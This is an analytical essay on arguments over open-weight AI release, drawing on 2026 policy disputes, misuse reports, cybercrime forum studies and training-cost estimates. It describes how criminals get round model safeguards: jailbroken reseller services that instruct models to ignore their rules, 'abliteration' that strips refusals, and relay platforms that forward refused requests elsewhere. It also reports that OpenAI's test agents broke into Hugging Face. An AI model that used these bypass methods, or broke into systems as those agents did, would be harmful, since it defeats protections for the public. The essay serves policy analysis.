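# Deterrence, secret development and the open release of AI models

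## The claim and the terms it depends on

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that store what the model has learned. People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner, which can watch for misuse and cut users off. ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models. Meta's Llama series and many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. A developer cannot take weights back once it has published them, which is why governments, companies and researchers have argued for several years over whether the law should limit their publication.

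A common argument against such limits concerns malicious actors, meaning people, groups or states that intend harm. They do not obey AI rules, the argument goes, and they will get hold of dangerous AI in private whatever the law says. A limit on open release therefore disarms only honest people, who could have used the same models to protect themselves. Put that quickly, it sounds like one thought. It contains four premises, and they need different kinds of evidence:

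1. Malicious actors do not obey rules about AI.
2. Malicious actors can obtain or build capable models in private.
3. Restrictions therefore bind only the law-abiding.
4. Wide access to capable models helps defenders more than attackers.

Premise 3 is inferred from premises 1 and 2, and it fails if either of them fails. If a gang ignores every law but cannot get a capable model unless somebody publishes one, a limit on publication still stops it. The rule also stops a gang that could build a model in its basement but fears prison too much to try. Only a gang that is both willing to break the rule and able to do without published models is unaffected.

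Ability is also a matter of degree. A restriction still affects an attacker who gets an equivalent model a year later or at ten times the cost. The useful measure is the delay it causes, meaning how long after the date of an open release attackers would have gained the same capability without that release. Premise 2 also depends on what counts as "obtaining" a model. If an attacker privately obtains a capable model by downloading an open-weight one and altering it at home, premise 2 is true because of open release, so it cannot show that limits on open release are futile. It could show this only for models already in circulation, or for publishers in countries that the law does not reach.

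Premise 4 differs from the other three because its truth depends on the technology and on how quickly defenders can act, not on whether criminals obey the law. It also supports the conclusion separately. If attackers already have everything they need, a release gives them nothing, and even a small benefit to defenders is enough to justify it. Premise 4 matters when a release does give attackers a new capability and the question is whether defenders gain more from it than attackers do. An advocate of open release can therefore lose the argument about secret development and still win the argument about access, or the reverse.

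Deterrence by punishment discourages an act through the expected penalty, while deterrence by denial makes the act harder or less likely to succeed. Premise 1 is a doubt about punishment and premise 2 is a doubt about denial, so evidence that the threat of prison doesn't deter criminals is of little use in judging whether they can train a large model. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what attackers could do with the tools they would have anyway. In its strongest form, premise 2 is the claim that this risk is zero. Premise 4 concerns the offence-defence balance, which is whether a given capability or piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more.

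Safeguards are the measures that make a model or service refuse, filter or report harmful use. On a closed model, they run on the company's own computers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed that users had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. The company could see this use, and it banned and reported the accounts. Users of an open-weight model have the whole system, and they can remove the refusals the developer trained into it by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and it costs a small fraction of what building the model did. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless".

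### Earlier versions of the argument

The slogan form of the argument was in use in the debate over encryption more than thirty years ago. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released a free program for encrypting email, PGP (Pretty Good Privacy). A bill then before the US Senate contained a resolution that makers of communications equipment should leave the government a way to read encrypted messages. In *Why I Wrote PGP*, Zimmermann wrote, "If privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy." Another version of his text, reproduced in Living Internet's *Pretty Good Privacy (PGP)*, gives the slogan's factual premise, that intelligence agencies and the big arms and drug traffickers already had good cryptography and ordinary people mostly did not. The Clinton administration gave up most of its export controls on encryption at the end of 1999, and Zimmermann partly credits the spread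 of PGP.

That outcome doesn't settle the question for AI, because Zimmermann had an easier case to make. By his account, the traffickers already had access. Encryption also mainly protects the person who uses it, so he hardly needed a separate argument that wide access favours defence, though the FBI, which feared losing its wiretaps, disagreed. Both points are in dispute for AI models.

The argument came up again in 2023 in the debate over licensing, when a group of researchers, many with ties to OpenAI and Google, proposed government standards for developing the most capable models. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, replied that people who want to cause harm "can simply train their own models from scratch", or obtain existing ones through blackmail, bribery or theft. He estimated that training would cost about $100 million, which most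 governments and any large company could afford. He also thought limits on computing power could not be enforced, because volunteers could link their gaming machines over the internet and train a model together, though he granted that this would be difficult to organise. He proposed regulating the use of models rather than their development.

Howard's evidence is narrower than his conclusion. An organisation with $100 million to spend is a state or a substantial company. Stealing a closely held model takes insiders at the developer or hacking skill. Only pooling gaming machines would let people without money train a model, and in 2023 that was mostly a prospect. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) repeated his recommendation, urging legislators working on SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, to regulate systems in use rather than the underlying models.

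Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made this argument about states in July 2024, when Meta published its Llama 3.1 model. South China Morning Post's *Meta’s Zuckerberg puts faith in open-source AI* quotes him as writing that closing American models to keep them from China "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies". His reason was that America's adversaries are good at espionage and could steal a model, which fits on a thumb drive. This version of premise 2 involves no secret training, and it does not extend to a lone extremist, who has no intelligence service.

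### The dispute of July 2026

The argument became an immediate policy issue on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model to date at 2.8 trillion parameters. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that, on Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 generally scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but below Claude Fable 5. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the launch unsettled investors and that policymakers in Washington began to talk of a crackdown on Chinese AI.

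The industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 original signatories (Ergocun, 2026, *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*), including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Google and OpenAI, which had held back at first, joined over the following weekend, and by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories. Most of the letter is about economics: cheaper access for small firms, competition among suppliers and freedom from dependence on a single provider. On security, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose prohibition, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI and so "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities".

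That sentence assumes that attackers have advanced AI and leaves out how they got it. The signatories never claim that malicious actors train models in secret. Their security case rests on premise 4, which takes two forms. In the first, defenders use open models as tools to detect and simulate attacks on their own systems. In the second, outside researchers study the models themselves, find their flaws and build better safeguards for them. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, an essay Kevin Xu and a co-author published in June, had relied on the second form, citing the old programmers' saying that enough eyeballs make all bugs shallow. The first form can hold without the second, since a company may defend itself very well with an open model whose own safeguards any criminal can strip out.

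The signatories had a recent example of a defender using an open model. Earlier in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* reports that Hugging Face said it had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. The episode is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can obstruct a legitimate defender. It is weaker evidence for open release, since a closed service that relaxed its restrictions for vetted security teams would have met the same need. And because the attackers were a closed developer's own agents, the episode provides no evidence about what criminals would do with the same open weights.

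Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had not signed. He replied in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) on 27 July, the day Moonshot put K3's weights online. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build AI stronger than America's. He thought the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and its security ministry, and that publishing or withholding weights made no difference to that danger. His second fear was misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open weights were potentially riskier than closed models in this respect, but he saw no use in forbidding American businesses to run them, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US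 businesses".

So Amodei accepts much of the argument but not its usual conclusion. He grants a version of premise 2 for states, and his remark about businesses resembles premise 3. But he argues that secret training still requires chips and that China cannot make enough of them. In his view, a state may train in secret and still depend on inputs that others control, which directly contradicts premise 3. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) and mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He rejects premise 4 too, at least as a general rule, because he thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers, above all in biology. He would settle the question by testing, but he does not say what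 should happen to an open-weight model that fails its test, which is the most important detail for anyone who publishes weights.

Both camps had money at stake, though that doesn't settle whether premise 4 is true. White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, and Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield companies like his from competition. Nvidia, on the other side, sells the chips that open models run on.

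Not all publishers of open weights treat premise 4 as unconditional, either. In October, Moonshot announced a successor, K3.1 Pro, after removing data related to hacking from its training data. The company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, it still held that open models help more organisations secure their software. The filtered model scored 81.0% on the company's own cyber benchmark, which nobody outside the company has verified, compared with 90.5% for a similar unfiltered version.

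### The case for waiting

Scott Alexander's August 2026 essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, sums up the supporters' case with the slogan "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". Supporters argue that bad people will get open-weight models regardless, and that good people can use the same models to defend themselves. Alexander is not persuaded and says he would be shocked if the defenders won. He still opposes spending effort on a ban now, but for reasons unrelated to the slogan.

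Alexander's reasoning is political: the public hates to pay for protection against a disaster that has not happened but rushes to act after one has, so safety advocates should press for restrictions in advance only where the first warning would come too late. Takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that condition, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminal hacking does not meet it, because governments would step in after some billions of dollars in losses. Bioterrorism worries Alexander more, but he notes that the median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero, and that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He expects that two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax mailing would be enough to bring a ban.

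Alexander raises the strongest objection himself, which is that attempts are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may try anything between the time AI can enable a small disaster and the time it can enable a large one. He answers that AI would make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that the hacking alone would get people's attention. He gives less attention to a second objection, that a ban after the first disaster does not recall the weights people have already downloaded. The plan is therefore safe only if the models then in circulation fall well short of what a catastrophe requires. The plan also assumes that a late ban would accomplish something, which anyone who accepts premise 3 has to deny. On his reasoning, restrictions do work against outlaws, and the open question is when to impose them.

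### Which attackers, and which rules

Much of this disagreement arises because people have different attackers in mind. Zuckerberg was writing about Chinese intelligence, Amodei chiefly about the Chinese state, and Alexander about hackers and clumsy poisoners. Four kinds of attacker need separate treatment. An individual usually has little money and depends on what others publish or sell. A criminal group has funds and wants a profit, so higher costs may deter it even where the law does not. A terrorist group may accept death or prison if it can succeed, which makes punishment a weaker deterrent but does not make the group more technically skilled. A state can pay for training and keep it secret, and another country's criminal law has little effect on it. Premise 2 is most plausible for a state and least plausible for an individual, and evidence about one does not carry over to the other.

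"Restricting AI" is just as vague. A rule may target harmful use, such as breaking into a computer with a model's help; development, as a licence to train large models would; release, meaning the publication of weights; or inputs, above all chips. In November 2026, for example, the US government extended its chip controls to computing power that foreign customers rent remotely, as The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports. These rules apply to different people. A law against harmful use has to influence the attacker, while a rule on release applies to the publisher and a rule on chips applies to sellers and data centres, most of which are businesses with known addresses and a lot to lose. Premise 1, that malicious actors do not obey, therefore counts most against rules on use, which Howard recommended instead of controls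 on development.

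## How malicious actors obtain AI capability

Premise 2, that malicious actors can obtain or build capable models in private, covers at least five ways to acquire AI. They differ in how private they are, and the table lists them roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Route | What the actor needs | Who can see it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a commercial service under false pretences | An account, a plausible story and sometimes a false identity or location | The provider | The provider, by refusing requests and closing accounts |
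| Buying from a criminal reseller | A subscription fee and some trust in the seller | The seller, and the provider of any commercial model behind the service | That provider, or police who identify the seller |
| Running a modified open-weight model | Suitable hardware and moderate skill | The hosting site sees the download, but possibly nobody sees the use | Hosting sites can remove their copies, but nobody can recall the ones people have downloaded |
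| Stealing weights | An insider or skilled intruders, and hardware to run the model | The developer, if it notices | The developer, before the theft |
| Training from scratch | Chips, electricity, data and specialists | Suppliers of chips and computing power, perhaps intelligence services | Those suppliers and the governments that regulate them |

The order is rough because attackers may lack things other than money. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers describe the attackers they worry about by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. For instance, an open-weight model costs nothing to download, but a criminal who has money and little time may still prefer to pay a reseller.

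### Commercial services under false pretences

Hacking groups that work for governments use publicly available chatbots. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how such groups used Gemini, Google's own model, in late 2025. The Chinese group APT31 posed as a security researcher trying out a testing tool and asked Gemini to analyse possible weaknesses in specific American targets. The Iranian group APT42 gave Gemini the biography of a person it wanted to approach and asked for a persona that would draw a reply, and it also used Gemini to debug malicious software. UNC2970, a North Korean group that impersonates corporate recruiters, used Gemini to look up job roles and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies. The Russian cases Google described involved only influence operations, in which people in several countries used Gemini to produce propaganda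 and political satire.

A competent assistant could have done much of this work, but more slowly. Google found that the groups became more productive but saw no breakthrough capability in any of them. It also disabled their accounts.

Providers that monitor their services can still miss some misuse, though. In September 2025 Google found samples of malware it named HONESTCUE, which requests a short piece of code from Gemini and runs it as one stage of an attack. Google acknowledges that the request would probably not look malicious to anyone who saw it without the rest of the program. The malware's author seemed to be one person or a small group with modest skills.

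A better-known state case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, see no technical innovation in Anthropic's account. On their reading, the attackers used AI to coordinate ordinary open-source hacking tools on a larger scale. They also cite a rebuttal suggesting a high failure rate. Even if both points are right, a state-sponsored group found it worthwhile to run an operation through an American company that could monitor it.

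A September 2026 report by Anthropic (2026) describes further operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from fraud to conventional weapons. Only one involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that one user with links to Iran drew up recommendations for targeting US naval forces, and that three accounts aligned with a Chinese municipal security service used Claude for surveillance and repression abroad. The actors listed included criminals, suspected state-sponsored groups, spyware vendors and propaganda institutions, but not terrorist groups.

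Five of Anthropic's cases concerned biology. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a request for help with a grant application to make chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Such research can serve vaccine development, and the application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the request to a military research institute. Its safeguards blocked the request in May 2026. The request had come through an intermediary platform that bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions and was set up to pass anything Claude refused to other models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator returned under new identities.

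So Anthropic could see the attempt and end its own involvement, but it could not stop the platform from taking the request elsewhere. Its safeguards were also partly effective in another case. A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The safeguards blocked the researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models, but the work continued on weaker ones.

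According to CBS News, the users in Anthropic's cases were working scientists, and the company said it could not "assert that they intended harm". It presented the cases as evidence of what its models can do, which does not show that anyone would build a weapon. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* adds that Anthropic found about 35 distinct research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days, and that their motives were also uncertain. The cases show that trained people at institutions Anthropic meant to exclude could get some help from its models, but they are poor evidence of what an individual without a laboratory or a scientific education could do.

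### Criminal resellers

Someone who cannot get past a provider's safeguards can pay somebody else to do it. WormGPT, one of the first products of this kind, appeared in June 2023. *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* (The Record) traces it to an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies the model as GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. The service closed after the journalist Brian Krebs exposed its creator.

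Other sellers took over the name. Researchers at the security firm Cato Networks examined two later versions on BreachForums, a criminal forum. One, posted in October 2024, ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The other, from February 2025, ran on Grok, the closed model of Elon Musk's company xAI. Both sellers had used an existing model and written standing instructions for it to ignore its rules. Such services typically cost €60 to €100 a month, and some sellers offer a private installation for €5,000.

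The two versions might seem almost the same to a buyer, but the countermeasures available against them are very different. The Record quotes a Cato researcher who thinks xAI could look for the sellers' instructions in its traffic and cut off their access, though he expects the sellers to keep coming back. Mistral can't cut off a seller who runs Mixtral on their own machines.

A seller's description of a product is weak evidence of private development. The seller of Xanthorox, for example, advertised it as a custom, self-hosted AI that could write malware and phishing messages. Google Threat Intelligence Group investigated and found that the seller had combined several commercial products, including Gemini, with open-source software. Google then shut down the accounts behind Xanthorox. An observer who relied on the advertisement would have wrongly recorded a criminal group as having its own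 model.

Resellers that depend on commercial models need large-scale access, and some steal it. Google describes a black market in API keys, the credentials that let a program call a commercial model. Thieves collect the keys from badly secured software, and the rightful owner pays the bill. Because the traffic appears to come from a legitimate customer, the provider may take longer to identify the misuse.

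### What criminals get from these tools

Hughes, Collier and Thomas provide the broadest evidence on whether such tools are useful to ordinary cybercriminals. They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels spanning more than 15 years. Their search for AI-related terms found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. They used software to sort the threads by topic and read a sample of about 3,200. One of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. A revised version of the study extends the collection to 10 July 2026, with 575 threads in the sample for close reading.

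The close reading was necessary because automatic sorting was unreliable. The researchers used an open-weight language model to pick out threads about AI-assisted coding. About 80% of its selections were relevant, but it almost always misclassified what the people in them were doing, and it disproportionately selected long posts about programming. A study based only on its selections would have missed the more common uses of AI found in the random samples.

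Hughes and colleagues found that forum members had mostly adopted mainstream, legitimate products. Interest in "Dark AI", as they call services such as WormGPT, was intense, but much of it consisted of requests for free access and speculation about the future. They found no significant evidence that beginners had used these services to learn hacking or to produce working tools. The developers of one much-publicised service conceded in 2024 that it was a freely available model without restrictions, and that a user could do as well or better with a jailbroken ChatGPT. (Jailbreaking means getting round a model's safeguards by the way one phrases requests.)

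Low-skilled actors gained little because their work seldom depends on writing new code. Ready-made scripts already circulate on the forums, and a beginner who cannot read code cannot tell which part of the AI's answer is wrong. Skilled members saved time, mainly on routine programming that legitimate businesses also need. AI made the most difference to activities that were already heavily automated: websites that manipulate search rankings to earn advertising income, networks of social media bots, and some romance scams. The researchers found no credible account of a member using a language model to discover a new software vulnerability. From January 2026, many members started using Claude for coding, but beginners still complained about the results.

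Early jailbreaks worked well against the models' safeguards, but after late 2024 members complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many of them said the Chinese model DeepSeek was less strict than its American rivals. The researchers conclude that safeguards make misuse hard enough to keep it from growing, even though a determined attacker can get through. This counts against premise 3, that restrictions bind only the law-abiding, because these people have little respect for the law and the safeguards affected them whether or not they agreed to comply.

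Some members turned to open models on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model. This is the private route that premise 2 requires, but it disappointed them. Hughes and colleagues report that these models were generally far worse than the commercial ones, ran more slowly and needed considerable hardware. How much the safeguards on a closed service hinder criminals therefore depends partly on the gap between closed and open models. A criminal who can get nearly the same help from a model at home has little reason to spend a week looking for a way to jailbreak a closed one. The study's data end 17 days before Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3 online, so they cannot show whether the newest open models have changed this. K3 is too large for an ordinary home computer, but a group with money could rent machines to run it.

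The forums in the study are also open to anyone, so the study leaves out invitation-only groups, most professional gangs and states. Forum members who have a profitable method also have a reason to keep quiet about it. The researchers answer that earlier innovations in cybercrime soon produced a trade in tools and guides, and that a real advance in AI would probably have done the same. This is a good reply for anything that earns more when its inventor sells it, but a weaker one for methods that are worth more to a gang that keeps them secret.

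### Modified open-weight models

Removing the refusals from an open-weight model has become routine. Developers can do this by fine-tuning the model or by "abliteration", which needs no further training. In abliteration, a developer finds the direction in the model's internal activations that produces refusals and removes it. CBS News searched Hugging Face for "abliterated" and found more than 8,000 models.

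Lin, Li and colleagues tried to count all the uncensored models on Hugging Face, meaning those without effective safeguards. The site had more than 700,000 language models, too many to test one by one. The researchers collected 17,104 candidates, most of them by searching for words such as "uncensored", and recorded which models and training data each had been built from. Using the developers' own descriptions, they labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and the same number as safeguarded. They then trained a classifier to label other models based on what they had been built from. For example, it would probably label a model uncensored if a developer had made it by fine-tuning another uncensored model on toxic data. As of July 2025, the classifier had identified 11,598 uncensored models. When the researchers put 55 harmful requests to a sample of 84, the models complied with 69% of them on average,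 compared with 23% for models with safeguards.

The total of 11,598 overstates the number of distinct models, because 8,647 of them, about three-quarters, are compressed versions of other models, made to run on cheaper hardware. Download counts are also a poor measure of criminal demand, because the list includes ordinary base models that never had safeguards to remove. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has almost 20 million downloads, and people use it to build every kind of project. According to the study, ten models account for nearly half of all the downloads.

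The researchers found much less evidence of actual use. They identified 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play, some of it involving child sexual abuse, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One of the ten was WhiteRabbitNeo, which Hughes and colleagues describe as a product for penetration testing, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. The researchers also found 229 open-source programs built on uncensored models. Most had harmless purposes, and none of the 14 malicious ones was for hacking. The researchers found 32 listings involving uncensored models on three underground forums.

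These two studies are compatible, despite their very different tone. Lin and colleagues showed that supply is plentiful and that some criminals use it, while Hughes and colleagues found that most forum members preferred something else. Neither study can measure use on a private computer. In about a dozen of the 32 listings, skilled users explained how to build a local substitute for services like WormGPT, and a reader who followed the instructions would leave no further trace for researchers.

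Hosting sites can also do little about copies that already exist. Hugging Face generally acts on reports from users, and it had flagged only about 17% of the uncensored models in the study. A third of them had spread to other platforms.

### Theft and training from scratch

An attacker who stole a closed model's weights would have its full capability and could run it as privately as an open model. Google saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by any of the state groups it tracks. It did see companies and researchers use distillation to try to copy some of Gemini's abilities through its ordinary interface.

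Stealing access to a model is easier than stealing its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few workers at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the safeguards that normally block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and could contain it within 90 minutes because the workers never had the weights. The incident shows that a provider can fail to notice unauthorised use of its service for weeks.

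Training a model from scratch is the only route that doesn't rely on someone else's model. Neither Google nor the Cambridge researchers report a criminal group that has managed it. Google found that malicious actors struggle to develop custom models and use mature ones instead. Hughes and colleagues think that essentially nobody in the cybercrime underground has the resources or knowledge to develop a frontier model. Even hobbyists who make uncensored models rarely start from scratch. Of the 562 such models whose makers explained their modifications, Lin and colleagues found that 523 used a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and only 12 involved full training. The Record mentions some evidence of criminals recruiting AI specialists to make custom uncensored models, but the versions Cato examined were adaptations of existing ones.

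### How far the missing cases count

In all these sources, malicious actors use models that somebody else built. The conclusion that none of them has a capable model of its own depends on whether anyone would have noticed one.

Scripps News quotes Anthropic as saying that AI providers have "threat-relevant visibility into real-world use that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". This is plausible, but each provider can see only how its own services are used. Google finds misuse of Gemini and Anthropic that of Claude, while nobody publishes a threat report on the models that people run at home. Commercial services make up a large share of the known cases partly because their providers monitor them, so the known cases cannot be used to estimate what share of all malicious use takes place there. The companies also have an interest in showing that their monitoring works.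 Hughes and colleagues warn more generally that security firms have an incentive to present small experiments as major threats.

A lack of reports that a group has secretly built a capable AI model is stronger evidence that it has not if such a project would probably have become public. To take invented figures, suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of group has built one. If such a project would have a 90% chance of becoming public, the lack of reports should reduce the estimate to about 1%. If it would have a 10% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 9%. The same lack of reports can therefore support different conclusions about different actors.

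Criminals who sell AI services have to advertise, and a seller with a superior model of its own would want customers to know, so silence about such a model is strong evidence that the seller doesn't have one. Researchers have examined several of these products and found that they ran on other people's models. A criminal gang that kept a model for its own use would be harder to detect, though it would still need specialists, a large amount of computing power and some way to recover the cost. The absence of known cases is fairly good evidence that gangs have not trained models from scratch, and stronger evidence that individuals have not, because individuals have less of everything on Zhang's list.

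A lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no one is quietly running a modified open-weight model, because doing so takes no large purchase or staff and might become visible only after an attack, if at all. Terrorist groups may be absent from Anthropic's report because they made little use of Claude, because Anthropic failed to identify them, or because they used something else.

A lack of public evidence is least informative about secret state projects, because a government has no need to advertise its model and can use its own data centres. The one piece of indirect evidence is that Chinese groups kept using Gemini and Claude even though this exposed their plans to American companies, which suggests that the people running those operations had no private model that suited them better. But a municipal security bureau or a hacking unit may not have access to its government's best model.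 Misuse reports cannot show whether a state has trained a model in secret, and better evidence would have to come from the chips, electricity and specialists that such a project would need.

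## What it takes to train a capable model in secret

Training a language model from scratch requires chips, electricity, data, skilled staff and enough money to cover some failed attempts. Chips account for most of the cost, so cost estimates usually start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

### The cost of a training run

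A standard approximation is C = 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how the parameter should change. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies the formula to INTELLECT-1, a model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

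OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in 2023, took several hundred times as much. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, puts it at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of AI computing power, can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. It spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is more realistic. The rest is division:

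- 2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 14 million chip-hours.
- On 10,000 chips, 14 million chip-hours take about 58 days.
- At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, they cost about $28 million.

Both assumptions can be adjusted. For one of the largest data centres, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 30% of their theoretical speed at 8-bit precision, which on an H100 means about 6 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That speed would shorten the run to 39 days. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the same $2 rate when it published the cost of its V3 model in December 2024. But rental prices change with demand, and at $4 the run would cost $56 million.

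A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of xAI's Grok 4, needs 25 times as much of everything. The power figures in the table are calculated from the estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) of about 130 megawatts (MW) for 100,000 H100s.

| | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-4) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 14 million | 350 million |
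| Chips needed to finish in 58 days | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| Power | 13 MW | 325 MW |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $28 million | $700 million |

Electricity adds little to the cost. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the smaller run would use about $1.8 million worth. Power use matters more as a way to detect the run, because few buildings draw 13 MW day and night.

These are also the costs of renting, and a cloud company can see who is using 10,000 chips at once. Anyone who wants to avoid that has to buy the chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, lists one alleged consignment of about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million at the manufacturer's price, and a black-market order of 2,400 for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At those prices, a private cluster big enough to repeat GPT-4 in two months would cost between $250 million and $500 million up front, about ten times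 the rent or more. The owner could later reuse the chips or sell them.

Data are easier to get and hide than chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and much of the text that developers use comes from public web pages. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, explains that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical objects that governments can count and withhold.

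Skilled people are harder to replace. They choose the model's design, notice when training has gone wrong and keep thousands of chips working together. DeepSeek's published cost left out its earlier research and experiments, and a team that has never trained a large model would probably waste more compute. If experiments and failed runs used twice as much compute as the final run, renting the chips for a GPT-4-sized project would cost $84 million, excluding salaries.

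### An old capability gets cheaper while the frontier moves away

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold every year, then after three years matching GPT-4 would take 1/27 of the compute of its original training run, or about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is half a million chip-hours, which 1,000 chips could finish in three weeks for about $1 million.

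Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability is falling. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimated in 2020 that the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition had halved every 16 months. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that efficiency gains had reached about fourfold a year.

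| Assumed improvement per year | Compute needed after three years | Cost of the GPT-4 run by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (Hernandez and Brown) | about 1/5 | $5.9 million |
| 2.8-fold (Ho and colleagues) | about 1/23 | $1.2 million |
| Threefold | 1/27 | $1.0 million |
| Fourfold (Amodei) | 1/64 | $0.4 million |

The threefold assumption is close to Ho's central estimate, but his team measured how well models predict text, which may not reflect how useful they are to a criminal. A secret developer also benefits only from methods that somebody has published or leaked. Frontier companies keep many of their methods secret, so the cost probably falls more slowly for an outsider than for OpenAI.

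Epoch AI estimates, however, that the compute used in the largest training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. According to the UN brief, it doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year. At these rates, the compute used in the largest run grows between 64-fold and 125-fold in three years. A group with a fixed budget can therefore train a better model every year and still fall further behind the leading companies.

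Whether that lag protects anyone depends on the type of harm. A model that can guide someone through making a poison can still do so after better models appear. But an old model may lose its value to a hacker, because defenders may be using newer models to find and repair the same weaknesses. The claim that small groups will soon be able to train "dangerous AI" at home could therefore be true for harms like poisoning but false for harms like hacking.

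### Distillation

A developer can save most of this compute through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. If developers can buy those answers, few of them need to steal the teacher's weights.

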